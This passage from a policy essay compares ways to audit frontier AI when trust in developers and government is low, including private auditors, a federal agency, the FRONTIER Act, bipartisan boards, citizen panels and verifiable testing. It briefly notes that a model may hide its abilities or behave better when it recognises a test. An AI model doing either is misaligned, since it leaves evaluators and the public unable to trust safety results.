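The most serious weakness is how auditors are paid. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the verdict knows that a harsh report could lose it the next contract. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested prefer lenient garages, and garages respond by passing more cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.

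The best evidence for a remedy comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the factory they audited. These auditors were also assigned to factories at random, and some of their readings were rechecked, so the source of payment may not explain the whole improvement.

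A similar pool, an industry levy or insurers could pay for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other industries often limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's revenue, which would be hard to meet with so few leading AI developers.

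Someone who distrusts the president might welcome a private auditor, since a new administration could not replace it, but people who distrust the industry would have little reason to believe an auditor the developer had picked and paid. A common pool would help, but it would need an administrator. If that were a federal official, the president's opponents would have the same doubts about the auditors as about the government.

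### A single federal agency

Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, a company tests its own drug and sends the data to the agency, whose staff decide whether the company can sell it. Taxes and company fees pay for the reviews. The president appoints the agency's head with the Senate's consent, and the agency publishes its scientists' reviews of the drugs it approves. Applied to AI, this design would move the final decision on whether to release a system from the developer to a public body.

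The most drastic of several proposals in Congress is the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced" and have complete access to developers' data centres and computer systems. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a milder draft by Senate negotiators, which would let the government block unsafe models, give developers a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. OpenAI's blueprint, summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would also override state AI laws and would strengthen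 the Commerce Department's existing testing centre.

An agency with its own staff and legal powers should appeal to people who distrust the industry, unless they think the industry has captured it. It would appeal much less to people who distrust the government of the day. The CDC lost most of its Democratic supporters within a year of a change in leadership, and an AI agency would face the same risk with a shorter track record to protect it.

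Congress used to be able to partly shield an agency from presidential control by putting it under a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, but a new AI agency could hardly claim such a history.

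In the ruling, the court treats enforcing Congress's rules against private companies as executive power, which the president must control. An AI agency that could block a release would almost certainly be using executive power, so giving it that authority would also give the president power over its leaders.

Congress can still regulate how an agency decides. It could require the career scientists to publish their recommendation before the director rules on it, so that anyone could see when a political appointee had overruled them. The CDC's vaccine committee once did something similar by voting in public. A president could still fire the scientists' boss or choose a more agreeable one, but people would notice. The usual objection is that staff may write more cautiously if they know their advice will be published. That seems acceptable, because a public document is more useful to sceptics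 than a secret one, even if it is less frank.

### Public and private assessors together

In most dangerous industries, government and private firms share the auditing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard safety was to verify and how sensitive the information auditors needed was. Governments generally did more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market.

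Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the tests that need access to an AI model's inner workings or involve national security, such as tests of whether a model can help make weapons. Private firms would check management, most security practices and performance on standard tests, under government supervision. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this, many of them technical specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in total work on independent safety testing of the most capable AI.

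The comparison shows how industries divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the nine systems performed. Some of their measures are crude, such as counting news articles to gauge public concern. They also rate public bodies as highly independent because these bodies have fewer conflicts of interest with industry, but this rating does not measure independence from the president. Someone who distrusts the government would think their plan assigns the most frightening tests to the wrong institutions.

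The leading American proposal for a mixed system is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Commerce Department official would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. Developers would publish a report with each new model, though they could remove trade secrets and security details. They would also have to tell the government about critical safety incidents. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan. The endorsement may make people who distrust the industry more suspicious of the plan.

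A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the licensing official's job and lets the commerce secretary fill it. That official would also write the rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest, so a new administration could change which auditors count as independent without asking Congress.

The bill suits a country with divided trust in one respect, because state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, could choose to receive the incident reports and enforce the penalties themselves. Since both parties always hold some of these offices, the president's opponents would have somebody on their side who had seen the evidence. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override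 state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

None of these proposals does much to help critics whom no developer would hire. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and campaigners with many of the most important discoveries of harm from algorithms, often made at legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed groups that had investigated it. By contrast, the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments, and required readers to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could see it. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be no better than a self-assessment if the company selects and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor can see.

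Brundage and colleagues would give good-faith testers a legal "safe harbour" that protects them from lawsuits and account bans if they follow disclosure rules. Developers reasonably object that a criminal looking for weaknesses could claim to be doing research. Limits on what testers may keep and publish would reduce that danger but not remove it. For public trust, the protection is probably worth the risk, because a sceptic has more reason to believe a hostile critic who looked hard and found nothing than a friendly auditor who did the same.

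### Assessors with different sponsors

A country could also let several assessors test the same model, each with its own funders and way of choosing leaders. They might be a federal agency, a state regulator, a foreign institute and a nonprofit that has criticised the developer. Each could publish its own findings, so a president who took control of one would not control what the public heard.

Agreement between assessors is most informative when they had separate access to the model, used different tests and would have gained something by disagreeing. Two assessors who rely on the same data from the developer could share the same mistake, as happened to some extent with the foreign reviews of the 737 MAX. Agreement is also more informative if the assessors have disagreed before, because assessors who always reach the same verdict provide little more evidence than one would.

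Deciding what happens when assessors disagree is harder. Suppose two assessors independently test 200 systems, half of which are safe. Both approve 95 percent of the safe systems, but the strict assessor approves 10 percent of the unsafe ones and the lax assessor approves 80 percent.

| Rule for release | Safe systems released, out of 100 | Unsafe systems released, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The strict assessor decides alone | 95 | 10 |
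| The lax assessor decides alone | 95 | 80 |
| Either approval is enough | Nearly 100 | 82 |
| Both must approve | 90 | 8 |

If both assessors must approve a system, the result is the same whichever one is lax. Democrats and Republicans could disagree completely about which assessor to distrust and still expect only 8 unsafe systems to get through. Requiring both approvals also holds back a few more safe systems. That number could rise steeply, because the example assumes that neither assessor refuses a safe system for political reasons. If one of them blocked half of all safe systems to win concessions from a developer, fewer than 50 safe systems would reach the market.

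The public also cannot tell from a veto which assessor was right. If assessors disagree about a fact, such as how often a safeguard failed, they can repeat the test together and publish the result. If they agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is acceptable, more testing will not settle the disagreement. Somebody with legal authority then has to decide and explain why, and people who dislike the decision can at least see that it rested on a judgement about risk rather than on disputed evidence.

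Bipartisan boards are meant to bring members backed by rival parties into one institution. The Federal Trade Commission normally had three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Trump fired both Democrats in March 2025. When the Supreme Court temporarily let one of the removals stand, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence". In 2026, the court ruled that such dismissals were lawful.

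The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require more than a simple majority for a board to act, so that at least one minority-party member would have to agree. Congress could also set a minimum number of members who must be present. These rules would stop one party from acting alone, but they make paralysis more likely. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, has six seats, gives neither party more than three and needs four votes to act. It has often deadlocked, and in 2025 it lost too many members to act.

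A deadlocked AI board would keep a model off the market if developers needed its approval, but would allow the release if the board had to vote to block it. Developers would have good reason to push for the second rule, and the public could easily fail to notice it.

State and foreign assessors are harder for a president to paralyse. A state regulator answers to different voters than the president does. California already has a law on the most capable AI models, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state applies it will affect AI governance well beyond California. But many Republicans would see a California regulator as a Democratic body. Foreign governments appoint and pay their own testers, so an American president cannot fire them. But those testers need access to American models, and some Americans would resent a foreign veto.

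An international body could have a stronger claim to neutrality. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accountants after the Enron scandal. The new body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel bad ones. Several governments would appoint and remove its members, so that no single government could capture it. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that accounting firms open to inspection by the American board did better audits than firms it could not inspect.

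That plan would be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling if the board could punish American firms under federal law, because the president would presumably have to control the board. A board that worked through contracts might avoid the problem. Auditors would agree to its inspections in return for accreditation, and customers or insurers would reject auditors without it. The board would be much weaker than a regulator, but the next president could not take it over.

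### Citizen panels and community auditors

Another option is to let a panel of ordinary people judge AI systems. A government, university or charity usually pays for the panel and recruits members at random or from the communities a system affects. The members hear from experts and publish their conclusions. Distrustful people may identify more easily with the panel's members than with officials or engineers, but whoever chooses the experts has a lot of influence over what the panel learns.

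Ordinary people seem capable of evaluating AI systems, at least on questions of fairness. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to evaluate 13 scenarios in which governments used algorithms to help make decisions, after following a worked example about a fictional social worker. The participants adjusted their judgements to the situation, and their views of which systems were riskiest broadly matched an expert assessment. They were less consistent about what to do, since they did not always prioritise fixing a bias they had noticed.

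Jackson and colleagues did not test whether the panel's conclusions changed anyone else's mind. The best evidence on that comes from votes. In 2010 a panel of 24 randomly chosen Oregon voters studied a proposal for longer minimum prison sentences, and most opposed it. In a survey experiment, people who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the proposal. The proposal still passed with 57 percent of the vote, probably in part because many voters never read the statement.

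In 2005, 58 percent of voters in the Canadian province of British Columbia supported a new electoral system designed by a randomly selected citizens' assembly, just short of the 60 percent required. Researchers found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its plan, partly because they saw its members as people like themselves. When the province voted on the same system again four years later, support fell to 39 percent. A panel can evidently persuade outsiders who hear about it, but the effect may not last.

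Neither vote was about a technical safety claim. A panel could sensibly discuss how much risk the public should accept, or whether a developer had answered its critics, but it would have to rely on experts to determine whether a model was hiding its abilities. Under low trust, its main value may be in choosing the questions and watching the experts answer them.

### Reducing the need for trust

Some devices help whoever does the assessing. They work by giving opponents something to check, or by making an assessor pay for being wrong.

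Publishing test methods and raw results is the most direct of these designs. Public release was the most effective feature of the election audits that Jaffe and colleagues studied. The main objection is again security, because developers could train models on the published questions and some questions are dangerous to publish.

Assessors can publish less and still prove something. Before a test, an assessor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the questions and pass mark. This short code would change if anyone altered the file. Once the test was too old to be useful, the assessor could release the file and anyone could confirm that it matched. Secure computing systems can also let outsiders run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small AI systems that were not in commercial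 use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result. If Anthropic had been required to set a pass mark in advance for its influence-campaign test, it could still have argued that the test was outdated, but everyone would have known that the model had failed. However, fixed criteria can miss new dangers, since models may change within months. Assessors could handle this by adding tests freely while still reporting the results of the ones they had promised. Brundage and colleagues also want testers to have some freedom to explore, because unscripted attacks often reveal failures that nobody thought to look for.

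Critics can repeat a reproducible test, but if the test is misleading, they will get the same misleading answer. An AI model that recognises a test may behave better every time the test is run. Similarly, a study of 205 English hospitals, which Raji and colleagues cite, found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspections. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use would help, as would unannounced checks on the model customers actually use.

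Incident reports supply some of that evidence. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections, and the national database of suspected vaccine side effects has helped to identify real problems. Such systems also miss problems. Raji and colleagues note that people in poor neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about local nuisances, so a low number of reports can mean that people did not expect a response. Raw reports can also mislead in a distrustful country. Opponents of vaccines often cite entries in the side-effects database as proof of harm, although anyone can file one and an entry does not show that the vaccine caused the problem.

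American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which passes the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration without the pilots' names. AI engineers might likewise be more willing to report problems to a body that could not punish anyone.

Liability and insurance rely on self-interest. If a developer had to pay for the harm its models caused, its insurer would have a reason to check those models carefully, which could somewhat reassure even someone who thought both companies were greedy. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the developer and the insurer, so neither would bear the full cost. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for everyday harms, and report that some insurers are already moving to exclude AI from their policies.

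Investors may not discipline companies much either. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73 percent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

### How the designs compare

The table rates each design as its supporters propose it. The word in brackets describes the strength of the evidence for that rating. "Strong" means consistent findings from several industries or a clear legal power, "moderate" means one good study or a few relevant cases, and "weak" means mostly argument or analogy. Almost none of the evidence is about AI.

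| Design | Independence from developers | Survival of a change of government | Checkability by opponents | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors that the developer chooses and pays | Low (strong) | High (weak) | Low (moderate) | Low: can withhold a certificate (moderate) |
| Private auditors that a common pool pays | Fairly high (moderate) | Depends on who runs the pool (weak) | Low unless they publish more (weak) | Low: can withhold a certificate (weak) |
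| Single federal agency | Fairly high, with a risk of capture (moderate) | Low (moderate) | Medium if it must publish its reasons (weak) | High (strong) |
| Private auditors under a federal licence | Medium (moderate) | Low to medium (weak) | Medium, higher if state officials see the reports (weak) | Medium (weak) |
| Bipartisan board | Medium (weak) | Low since the 2026 ruling (strong) | Medium (weak) | High on paper, but prone to deadlock (moderate) |
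| Several assessors with different sponsors | Medium to high (weak) | High (moderate) | High if each publishes separately (moderate) | High only if the law requires every approval (weak) |
| Citizen panels | High, if developers do not choose the experts (weak) | Medium (weak) | Medium (weak) | Low (moderate) |
| Published methods, fixed criteria and reproducible tests | Depends on who runs the tests (weak) | High once results are public (weak) | High for simple claims, low for catastrophic risk (moderate) | None without a regulator (strong) |
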